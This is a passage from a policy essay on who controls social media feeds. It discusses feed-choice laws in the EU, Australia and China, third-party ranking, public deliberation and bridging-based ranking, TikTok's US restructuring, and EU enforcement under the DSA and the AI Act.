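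Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the opposition leader promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The duty of care takes effect after 12 months, and a breach can cost a company A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Australians don't have a new feed control yet. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) explains that the vote gave the minister the power to require services to offer a choice of feed, and that the government is consulting on which services must do so and how the controls should work.

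### China's off switch

China has had a broader rule since March 2022. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation require providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop recommending immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags about them that are used for recommendations.

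The right to delete tags fills a gap in the European and Australian approaches. Ruth could remove "marathons" from her profile and keep "rowing" and "painting", instead of giving up all personalised recommendations to avoid one subject. This helps less if the recommender represents her as a long list of numbers rather than readable tags, because it can keep predicting her interest in running after she deletes the tag.

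The same provisions require providers to promote "mainstream values" and to display approved kinds of information prominently on home pages and lists of trending topics. Someone in China who switches off personalisation may therefore see more of what the state wants everyone to see. Switching off profiling makes a feed depend less on a person's past behaviour, but it doesn't determine who shapes the feed instead.

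| | EU | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | The largest platforms and search engines | Those the minister specifies | Providers of algorithmic recommendations generally |
| What people can choose | A feed without profiling | Under the government's plan, a default feed from followed accounts | Recommendations that ignore personal traits, or none |
| Correcting the profile | Not part of the feed rules | Possible through later rules | A right to choose or delete tags |
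| How long the choice lasts | Until changed, according to the Dutch courts | "Enduring", in a form still to be settled | Recommendations must stop at once, with no stated duration |

### What a date-ordered feed still decides

The accounts that post most can dominate a date-ordered feed, even if the platform doesn't profile the user. Suppose Ruth follows 100 friends who each post once a week and ten fitness trainers who each post five times a day. Her friends produce about 14 posts a day and the trainers 50, so the trainers fill about 78% of her feed, although they make up only 9% of the accounts she follows.

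Showing at most one post per account each day would reduce the trainers' share of the feed to about 41%. This rule doesn't use profiling either, so a platform could offer it under Article 38. Lawmakers can therefore protect people from profiling without requiring strict date order.

Angus and colleagues observe that even a chronological feed needs rules about what to include. The platform still decides what counts as spam, where ads go and which posts to remove. GeekRadar adds that the choice to see followed accounts doesn't cover what data the app collects. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, people who tried X's algorithm followed different accounts afterwards, so the accounts Ruth follows may also reflect years of recommendations.

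Some people would also lose protection. According to Angus and colleagues, YouTube spreads out videos that are harmless on their own but may harm teenagers who watch many of them, such as make-up videos for girls. A feed sorted only by date can't do this, but a non-profiled feed could still limit how often a subject appears for everyone. That would keep some of the protection without recording anyone's weaknesses.

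### Why the default matters, and how many people switch

Most people keep whatever setting they start with. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves, although both groups were free to choose. A feed matters less than a pension, so people may care even less about changing its default.

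Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 would take the trouble to get a feed of followed accounts, 20 would take the trouble to get recommendations, and 50 would accept either. Then 30 people end up with followed accounts if recommendations are the default, and 80 do if followed accounts are the default. In the first case, the platform could truthfully report that 70% of its users "chose" recommendations, even though 50 of those 70 people would have accepted either feed.

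Australia's notification is meant to avoid this by making everyone choose. Rintoul's *Social media laws* reports that the minister ruled out turning the algorithm off by default. The rules will have to specify which feed people get if they dismiss the message, since that feed will be the default in practice. The wording will also affect what people choose. When Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether an app could "track" them, most refused, but a request to "keep your feed relevant" would probably get a different answer.

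The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* describes the Australian prompts as recurring and contrasts them with the EU, where nobody has to mention the right to switch. An occasional reminder would help people who have changed their minds. But if a platform keeps prompting people who have already left the profiled feed, it will cause the fatigue that the Dutch court condemned, so it should mainly remind people who have never chosen a feed.

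Nobody outside the platforms seems to know how many people switch to a non-profiled feed. The DSA's transparency reports must cover matters such as moderation and user numbers, but not use of that feed. Fabbri reports that the Commission's enforcement team invited bids in August 2025 for research on how often people switch, which suggests that it lacked the figure almost two years after the largest platforms had to offer the option. The closest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which 24% of participants were using X's chronological feed before the study began. They were American volunteers on a platform that shows the two feeds side by side, so the share could be much lower on Instagram.

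Experts disagree about whether people will opt out of recommendations. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, quotes the software engineering professor Rashina Hoda, who worries that inertia will keep people using them. Ellese Ferdinands, a social media specialist, expects many to opt out and points to people who already take Sundays off from scrolling. Those breaks show some demand for relief, but not that people would give up recommendations for the rest of the week.

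Meta could help answer the question now by comparing the Netherlands, where users have had a lasting choice since January, with neighbouring countries, where they don't. It could measure how many people in each country used the non-profiled feed before and after the change. It could also compare the 4% of users whose redesign came late with the rest, if it chose them more or less at random. A useful report would give the share of people who ever switch to the non-profiled feed, the share still using it a month later, and the share of all viewing that takes place in each feed. If many people try the non-profiled feed and leave, the platform should find out whether they missed the recommendations or missed functions that it had removed.

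### Letting someone else do the ranking

Even when a platform permanently offers a second feed, it still controls both options. *Middleware for Dominant Digital Platforms* (2021), by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, proposed letting independent companies or organisations compete to filter, label or rank a platform's posts, with each user choosing a provider. Ruth could keep her friends and her account on Instagram while a museum, a newspaper or a running club ranked the posts in her feed. Fukuyama and colleagues call such services middleware, though "third-party ranking" describes this use of them more exactly.

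Their main concern was the power of a few companies to amplify or bury political speech for whole countries. It would be unwise to rely on those companies' good intentions. Breaking the companies up might not help for long, because people want to be where their friends are, so a new giant could replace the old one. Letting third parties rank the feed would keep the network whole but divide control over what people see.

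The social network Bluesky has offered something close to this since 2023. Its users have built tens of thousands of custom feeds, and MySky is one of them. Anyone can write a rule for a feed, and anyone else can add that feed to their app. This is how a post reaches Ruth through one:

1. Her friend publishes a post, which goes into a public record on the friend's server.
2. A relay collects the public records from across the network into a single stream.
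3. The operator of a custom feed reads the stream and keeps the posts that fit its rule, such as pictures of paintings.
4. When Ruth opens the feed, Bluesky asks the operator for it and passes on her account's identifier, so that the operator can tailor the order to her if it wants to.
5. The operator returns an ordered list of references to posts.
6. Bluesky fetches the posts themselves, removes any that its moderators or Ruth have blocked, and displays the rest.

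The operator doesn't have to run a social network, and it learns little about how Ruth reads unless the app sends it reports of her activity. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, calls networks of this kind a useful live experiment in separating a social network from its ranking, but not a finished model for regulators.

### Privacy, payment, moderation and concentration

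Bluesky's method works because nearly everything on the network is public. On Facebook, Ruth's friends share photographs with her, not with a ranking company she has hired. The legal scholar Daphne Keller raised this privacy problem in *Making Middleware Work* (2021), along with doubts about technical feasibility, revenue and the cost of judging content. Ruth can consent to sharing her own data, but not her friends' data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a quiz app that may have collected data on up to 87 million people through the installers' friends lists, or more than 300 for each person who installed it.

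How much the ranker sees depends on where the ranking happens.

| Where the posts are ranked | What the ranker sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the ranker's servers | The posts, and perhaps Ruth's behaviour | Her friends' data leaves the platform |
| On the platform's servers, with the ranker's software | Possibly nothing about individuals | The platform can slow or restrict a competitor |
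| On Ruth's own device | Nothing, if the software sends no data back | It can reorder only what the platform has already sent |

The second arrangement looks best for private posts, if a regulator can check that the platform runs outside software fairly. The third already works in browsers, as the extension in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment showed, but it is hard to do inside a phone app. It also depends on the platform allowing it. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer whose browser extension emptied users' feeds by automatically unfollowing all their friends and pages.

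Funding rankers is difficult. Suppose a ranker uses a language model to judge 500 posts each time Ruth opens the app, ten times a day, at a hundredth of a cent per post. This costs 50 cents a day, or about $180 a year. Judging each public post once for all users would cut the cost greatly, but the cost of judging a private post would be split among few readers. Volunteers can run simple feeds, and some people will subscribe to better ones. A ranker funded by advertising has the same incentive as the platform to keep Ruth scrolling. Platforms could instead give rankers a share of their revenue, but paying them per hour of viewing would create the same incentive.

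Moderation can't move entirely to the ranker. Every ranker would have to recognise illegal material in many languages, which Keller points out would duplicate a lot of work. Bluesky's arrangement is more practical, because the network removes prohibited posts whatever feed they come through. But a feed can do harm using only permitted posts. Someone could build one that collects extreme dieting advice, and the platform and the ranker could each blame the other. A ranker that serves many people should therefore have to name somebody who is accountable for its effects.

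Control over feeds may also become concentrated again, because most people will use whatever feed the app opens with, and a few well-known rankers could win most of the rest. On Bluesky, one hosting service ran most of the custom feeds when Leonhard Balduf and colleagues measured the network in 2024. A political party or a foreign government could also run a popular feed under a harmless name. Choice among rankers protects Ruth only if she can find out who runs each one, who pays for it and what it rewards.

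### Laws on interoperability

Large platforms have little reason to give competitors access, so third-party ranking on them probably needs a legal right of access. Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 and set to take effect in July 2026, would provide part of that right. It requires social media companies to let users move their personal data, including their social connections, and to support open protocols for sharing data between services users choose.

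This would make it easier for Ruth to leave, because she could take her posts and connections to a network with a better feed. It doesn't give an outside company the right to rank posts inside Instagram. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with competitors, and the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously, but it doesn't require those platforms to accept outside rankers either.

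A law that gives third-party rankers access to a platform should also require the platform to send them candidate posts promptly, keep a user's chosen ranker across sessions, and give the outside feed the same functions as its own. Without these duties, a platform could treat outside rankers the way Meta treated its non-profiled feed. The law should also limit what data a ranker may collect, and forbid it from keeping posts by the user's friends or using them for anything but ranking.

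### Will people choose feeds that confirm their views?

The most common objection to choice is that people will use it to avoid disagreement. Some evidence supports this. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from posts people said they wanted, those feeds contained fewer posts from the other political side. In a study of web searches published in *Nature* in 2023, Ronald Robertson and colleagues found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google's results had shown them.

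Facebook researchers reported in *Science* in 2015 that its ranking reduced the chance that users would see news from the other political side, relative to news from their own, by 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Users' own clicks reduced it by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals. Their choice of friends mattered more than either, so feeds that show only followed accounts may also be one-sided. But in experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers found no effect on polarization when they showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, so one-sided feeds may do less harm than critics fear.

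None of these studies tracked people for months after they chose among several rankers. The feeds they compare choice with also have problems. X's algorithm amplified hostile posts about the other side, and people rated those posts poorly. Some users who left it might therefore become less hostile even if they saw fewer opposing views. Fukuyama and colleagues accept that people may sort themselves into like-minded groups, but they consider this less dangerous than letting one company decide what everybody sees. That is a reasonable judgement about political power, but it doesn't help a person whose values the old feed has already narrowed.

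If Ruth has come to judge herself by her running times, she may pick the best feed for running posts. She would be choosing freely, but her choice would strengthen an influence she might reject on reflection. The menu should therefore include rankers that differ in their aims as well as their subjects, and let her try an unfamiliar one for two weeks without losing her present feed. It could also show her how each ranker would have ordered last week's posts. She could then compare actual selections, which are harder to misrepresent than descriptions of the rankers.

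## How to decide collectively what a feed should favour

Choosing her own ranker gives Ruth control over what she sees, but feeds also affect people who never chose them. Suppose videos of a hill path near her town do well in thousands of feeds. The path gets crowded, and the farmer who owns the fields beside it keeps finding the gates open. The farmer has no account, so better settings or more feeds to choose from won't help. Stray and colleagues mention that recommendations can send crowds to a formerly obscure place, and they count non-users among the people whose values should matter in a recommender's design.

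Every ranking favours something, and a company's product team usually decides what. The people affected could make part of that decision, such as whether viewing time should raise the score of posts about body shape in everyone's default feed. Someone has to settle who takes part, what they decide, how to combine their judgments, how the result enters the ranking and who may revise it later. A company that makes just one of these choices itself can keep most of its control.

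### Asking users, editors and random samples of the public

Surveys have had the clearest effect on feeds in use. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate earlier recommendations. Only a tiny fraction of users answer, so companies train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, then rank by the predictions. Stray and colleagues report that this is common in industry and warn that companies must keep checking the predictions against real answers.

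People who answer an app's survey don't choose the question or how much weight their answers get. The sample can also be skewed towards frequent users. If the survey appears on randomly chosen visits, someone who opens the app twenty times a day is twenty times as likely to see it as someone who opens the app once, and people who don't use the app never see it.

A company can also pay people to label content. Stray and colleagues describe how a news recommender might promote productive disagreement. Raters judge whether each list of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. A model learns to imitate their judgments and scores new lists. The most important decision comes before the rating, when someone defines "constructive".

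Public-service media let editors decide what to favour. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public-service value and lifespan, so its ranking can put a serious story above a more clickable one. The public has only indirect influence, through the politicians who set the broadcaster's remit. The method suits a newsroom, but no group of editors could rate everything people post on a large social network.

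A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people a more direct part. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time and evidence, and ask for recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly on feeds could include the farmer, because it can draw members from the whole population instead of only from users.

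Meta says it based its Community Forums on such assemblies. With Stanford University and polling firms, it recruits a representative sample in each country and helps participants with equipment, internet access and childcare. They study prepared material, discuss it online in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and question experts. Surveys before and after measure how their views change. The largest forum, on bullying in the "metaverse" (Meta's virtual worlds), drew more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Later forums, on AI, were smaller, with 1,545 participants in 2023, 887 in 2024 and 503 in 2025.

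The Behavioral Insights Team, which has run forums for Meta, calls them feasible and says they produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". There is less evidence that Meta acts on those recommendations. The one product change Meta names is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds. The forum most relevant to feeds was a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation with 257 participants, and Meta doesn't report changing its ranking as a result.

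### Letting people build the rule themselves

In all these methods, somebody else turns people's opinions into a formula. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this in *WeBuildAI* (2019), working with a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries, such as a short trip to a place with moderate need and a longer trip to a poorer one. Software used these choices to learn a model of each person's priorities, and each person could inspect their own model.

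For each donation, each model then ranked the possible recipients. A voting method called a Borda count combined these rankings by giving a recipient more points the higher each model ranked it and placing the recipient with the most points first. In tests on past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had.

Participation was more direct in this case than in the others, because people's judgments became the ranking rule. But the participants knew the service well, and each comparison contained most of what mattered. In a feed, comparing two posts can't show what a month of similar posts would do, so people designing one this way should compare whole weeks of posts.

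Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected people's reasons as well as their choices in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot asked each participant how an assistant should respond in a hard case, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. It then asked questions until it could describe the participant's value, meaning what they thought was worth paying attention to. Other participants judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These judgments form a network called a moral graph, in which the values that people most consistently judged wiser rank highest.

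Of the 500 Americans in the trial, 89% thought the result was fair, even if their own value did not win. The trial concerned chat assistants and didn't change a product. Its approach could still help with feeds, because people who disagree about which posts to favour may have reasons in common. For example, Ruth wants fewer videos about body shape and a friend wants more, but both may want teenagers to look after their bodies without being ashamed of them. But the chatbot might word everyone's values so agreeably that the record no longer shows their disagreement, even though it hasn't been resolved.

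### Rules for combining judgments

People's judgments will sometimes conflict, however they give them. Suppose a town's default feed has room for one of two posts. The town's users fall into two groups, one making up 60% of users and the other 40%. In the larger group, 90% approve of post A, but only 10% of the smaller group do. Post B has 55% approval in both groups. If the feed ranks posts by approval across all users, A wins with 58% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%) to B's 55%. But B wins, 55% to 10%, if the feed ranks posts by approval in whichever group likes them less.

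The second rule is a form of bridging-based ranking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains that most such systems look for "diverse approval", meaning approval from groups that would normally disagree. The version in the example is max-min agreement:

Score(i) = the lowest value of approval(g, i) across all groups g

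Here approval(g, i) is the share of group g that approves of item i. The rule gives a small group as much power as a large one to hold a post back.

X uses a different version for Community Notes, which are notes that users write to add context to posts. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. It doesn't ask for anyone's party. Instead, software infers the main division from past ratings, gives every rater and note a position on it, and predicts each rating roughly like this:

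Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

If one side finds a note helpful and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for most of the pattern in the ratings, and the note's own score stays low. If both sides find it helpful, the last term can't account for those ratings, so the note's own score rises. X publishes notes whose own score is high enough.

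The results of both versions depend on which groups they compare. Post B's 55% approval in each political group could come from 80% of men and 30% of women, if each group is half men and half women. Bridging between parties would rank B first, while bridging between men and women would give it a score of only 30%. The choice of groups determines which disagreements count, and an assembly should make that choice or at least see its effects. *Bridging Systems* (2023) also cautions that simple examples leave out much of what either engagement ranking or bridging can do. The gains so far are small, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

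### What bridging can suppress

In Post C, members of the smaller group show the police searching them without cause. Almost all of the smaller group approves of the post, but most of the larger group does not.

| Post | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Average of all users | Average of the two groups | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | **58%** | 50% | 10% |
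| B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | **55%** |
| C | 20% | 95% | 50% | **57.5%** | 20% |

Each rule picks a different winner. Averaging all users favours the larger group's post, and giving the groups equal weight favours the protest post. Max-min agreement favours the post nobody minds much. C loses under this rule because the people it criticises, or those who would rather not hear about it, don't like it.

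Some protests that most people now consider justified were unpopular at the time. In 1961, Black and white activists known as the Freedom Riders rode buses together through the American South to challenge segregation. A Gallup poll that year found that 61% of Americans disapproved of what they were doing and 22% approved. A feed that required approval from both sides would probably have shown very little about the Freedom Riders.

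Low approval doesn't make a protest justified, though. A post that spreads a vicious rumour about the larger group could get the same percentages as C. A rule that uses only approval rates would treat the two alike, so somebody has to read the posts to tell them apart.

A platform can limit the damage by using bridging only where the aim is to find agreement, such as choosing context notes or ordering the comments under a post. It could also reserve places for each group's own favourites. In a list of ten posts, bridging might fill six places and each group's favourites might fill two. C would then appear, but so would A and other posts that one side enjoys and the other hates. A town that wants to hear its minorities will probably have to accept some of these posts.

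### Turning a decision into a ranking rule

If an assembly decides that viewing time shouldn't count for posts about body shape, engineers can set the weight on viewing time to zero for any post that a classifier puts in that category, and an auditor can check that they did. A recommendation to "put well-being first" lets the company choose both the measure and its weight. The company could make that weight tiny, as it could with written requests. The assembly should therefore decide the weight as well, after seeing sample feeds with different values. Or it could set a result, such as a maximum share of posts about body shape in the default feed, and leave the engineers to achieve it.

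Later changes to the feed can unintentionally undo what the group decided. Stray and colleagues describe how companies handle this problem internally. After a team improves the diversity of a news feed, for instance, it may set a "guardrail", a numerical limit on how much other teams' changes can reduce that diversity. A guardrail would protect a public decision if the company had to go back to the group before loosening it.

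The decision should also expire after a couple of years, because people's values change. The feed may have shaped the members' views too, so the group should include people who don't use the app and should hear evidence from outside it.

### Whether new owners give the public control

Changing who owns a feed does not necessarily give its users a say in what it favours, as TikTok's recent restructuring shows. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American operations or see the app banned, partly because it feared that China's government could use the feed to influence Americans. A joint venture took over in January 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps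 19.9%. The venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and decide what to moderate. Its seven directors all come from TikTok, investment firms or technology companies, and the announced structure does not give the app's more than 200 million American users a board seat or a vote.

American officials have treated the matter as one of corporate control. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal employees may use TikTok because ByteDance no longer has a controlling stake. Its evidence that the venture is retraining the algorithm was a letter from the venture's own general counsel. The opinion may answer who can give orders to the company, but Ruth could have no influence over TikTok under either owner.

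Even the new owners' control may be incomplete. Sifaoui (2026) writes in *The TikTok saga* that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. Markey (2026), a US senator who opposed the 2024 law, sent the venture a letter in May asking which parts of the system ByteDance still controls and what retraining will cover. Markey's letter cites a Justice Department official's statement that the code has about two billion lines, which Oracle had estimated would take three years to review.

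After the takeover, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of President Trump. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues compared posts about politics with posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered, which fits TikTok's explanation that its servers had failed. The researchers found no evidence of broad suppression, but TikTok releases too little data for them to rule out a subtler change.

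TikTok's feed already had political leanings before the sale. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts. An earlier version was titled *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Nobody can tell from a list of shareholders whether that skew remains. This supports the argument in MacCarthy and Schonander's *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (2026) that the new safeguards need further transparency measures.

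Public or cooperative ownership could give people more say over a feed. A public broadcaster has a legal remit, and the users who own a cooperative could elect its board. Either kind of owner would still need a way to decide what the feed favours.

### Capture, majority rule and weak mandates

Governments and companies both have reasons to try to capture any such procedure. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors allege that the president directed the sale to "a consortium of his allies and benefactors". The investors have money at stake, but their claim describes a real danger of involving governments in who controls a feed. Companies can capture a forum less visibly, by choosing what it discusses. Meta chooses the topics of its forums, so participants have discussed how AI agents should behave but not whether viewing time should count in deciding what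 a feed shows.

Choosing an assembly's members by lot makes it hard for lobbyists to control who takes part. An independent body could also protect the agenda from lobbyists by choosing the topics, accepting petitions from the public and publishing all the material that members receive. Experts and moderators would still have some influence over the outcome, as they do in any assembly.

A majority can harm a minority even when nobody captures the process. If most people in Ruth's town dislike posts about her religion, a fair vote could bury them. China's requirement to promote "mainstream values" shows how far a government can take the idea of a common standard. The best safeguard is to limit what the group may decide. It can set the default feed, but individuals keep the right to choose another, and the group can't vote on basic rights.

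This reply doesn't help the farmer. If everyone can opt back into videos of the hill path, the crowds will return. Protecting people outside the app sometimes requires a limit on every feed. Such a limit should be as narrow as possible, and it needs evidence of harm and a stronger justification than a limit on the default. For example, the platform could stop recommending posts that give the path's exact location but still recommend Ruth's other running videos.

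Existing forums do least to answer the objection that their mandate is weak. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced them as "a new method for making decisions", but Meta now says that the results "inform" its products and policies. Facebook had promised more in 2009, when it said that users' votes on its policies would be binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million voters, and the company abolished the votes.

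A random sample avoids the turnout problem, because a thousand people chosen by lot can represent a billion users reasonably well. But before the company knows what they will recommend, it should name the ranking decision they will affect and promise that within, say, 90 days it will either carry out their recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. It should also give outsiders enough data to check whether the feed changed.

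## How to hold the provider responsible

A company can promise to carry out an assembly's recommendation, or to respect Ruth's instruction about running posts, and then break the promise. The tracing condition requires someone who understands what the feed does to people and has to answer for it. Companies have little reason to create that role voluntarily, because whoever fills it will find expensive problems, but the law can give them a reason. The EU has tried to do this with a yearly cycle of checks, while American states have relied mainly on lawsuits and on narrower laws about children.

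### The DSA's yearly cycle

The cycle applies to the same very large platforms that must offer a non-profiled feed. Article 34 of the DSA requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. The listed risks cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. A change in what people value is not on the list, so a platform has to consider one only if it leads to a listed harm, for example if Ruth's new standard for her body damages her mental health.

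Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it finds with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain internal data to study the risks.

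Article 41 comes closest to tracing because, if the arrangement works, somebody senior will always have known about the risks. The company must appoint a head of compliance who is independent of the product teams and reports directly to top management, and top management must review at least once a year how the company handles these risks.

When the European Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings, demand documents and send the company preliminary findings. The company may inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

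### How each step can become paperwork

A company can complete every step of this cycle without learning whether its feed harms anyone. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how this can happen, using TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme can harm people even if each video follows its rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Readers can't tell from these ratings how likely TikTok thinks it is that someone who watches one weight-loss video will be shown dozens more.

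The evidence for the safeguards was weaker still. TikTok's main measure against repetition is "dispersion", which spreads out similar videos. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its user tools, but not how the tools affected them.

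An audit that follows such an assessment will have the same gaps. TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, so an auditor can confirm that dispersion exists and that staff adjust it, but has no limit to test it against. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA tries to protect the auditor's independence by excluding firms that sold the platform other services in the previous year and by banning fees that depend on the result. These rules do more to limit financial influence on auditors than to prevent vague assessments. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first round of published risk reports and complained that the platforms had concentrated on what users post, said too little about design and recommenders, and offered little data to show that their measures worked.

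In *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling suggested a better method, starting with a specific risk scenario and choosing measurements that fit it. For Ruth's feed, the scenario might be that an adult who watches five weight-loss videos to the end then gets more than twenty other weight-loss videos in the next hundred. Passing this test would be informative because the company could fail it.

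Researcher access could supply the missing evidence, but a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Article 40 also doesn't let researchers change anyone's feed, only obtain data, so they can't use it to run new trials to measure induced shift. They can ask for the results of trials the company has already run, which may be revealing. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, who took his own life in 2022 at age 16, after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he belonged to a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

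Companies use control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, so running a trial was not wrong in itself. But someone decided how large the group would be, whether it should include teenagers and when the trial should stop. Tracing requires a record of who made those decisions and what they knew.

The last step of the cycle is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and almost three years later it has not reached a decision on the recommender. X, by comparison, changed its published weights within a few months. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision of this kind under the DSA, but that case concerned deceptive verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not ranking.

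### The Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings that directly concern feeds. These are accusations that the companies may still rebut, and none has become a decision.

The February findings concerned TikTok's addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026)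 reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

In July the Commission made a similar accusation about Instagram and Facebook, alleging that Meta had failed to adequately protect users' mental health, including children's (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The Commission told Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Meta can formally respond before any decision, and the maximum fine would be about $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

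The findings of 6 November, again on TikTok, were about what the feed selects, while both of those earlier cases were mostly about how long people stay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people who are interested in sadness, isolation or body image more of the same. The Commission alleges that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor took effective measures against it. Officials told Martin that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

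Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission suggests TikTok rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing.

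The November case matters most for control over values because it concerns whether a feed follows a person's stated wish when her behaviour conflicts with it. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They said they had enough information without the exact algorithm, which supports the idea that an auditor can test a recommender by its results.

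Dropping viewing time is a sensible remedy, but it would not be enough alone, because a feed that ranks by likes can still narrow.

The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. This is reasonable during an investigation, but the public then has to take the result on trust. The Commission could publish the methods once it reaches a decision and use new ones for the next case.

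Officials also called the case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. According to Martin, the act would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this rule nearly useless, because a platform could comply by giving survey answers a tiny weight.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

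The EU has a law that bans some manipulation outright. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show that Ruth's feed broke the main ban, a regulator would have to establish all of the following:

1. The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
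2. These had the aim or the effect of materially distorting her behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore took a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision caused significant harm to her or somebody else, or was reasonably likely to.

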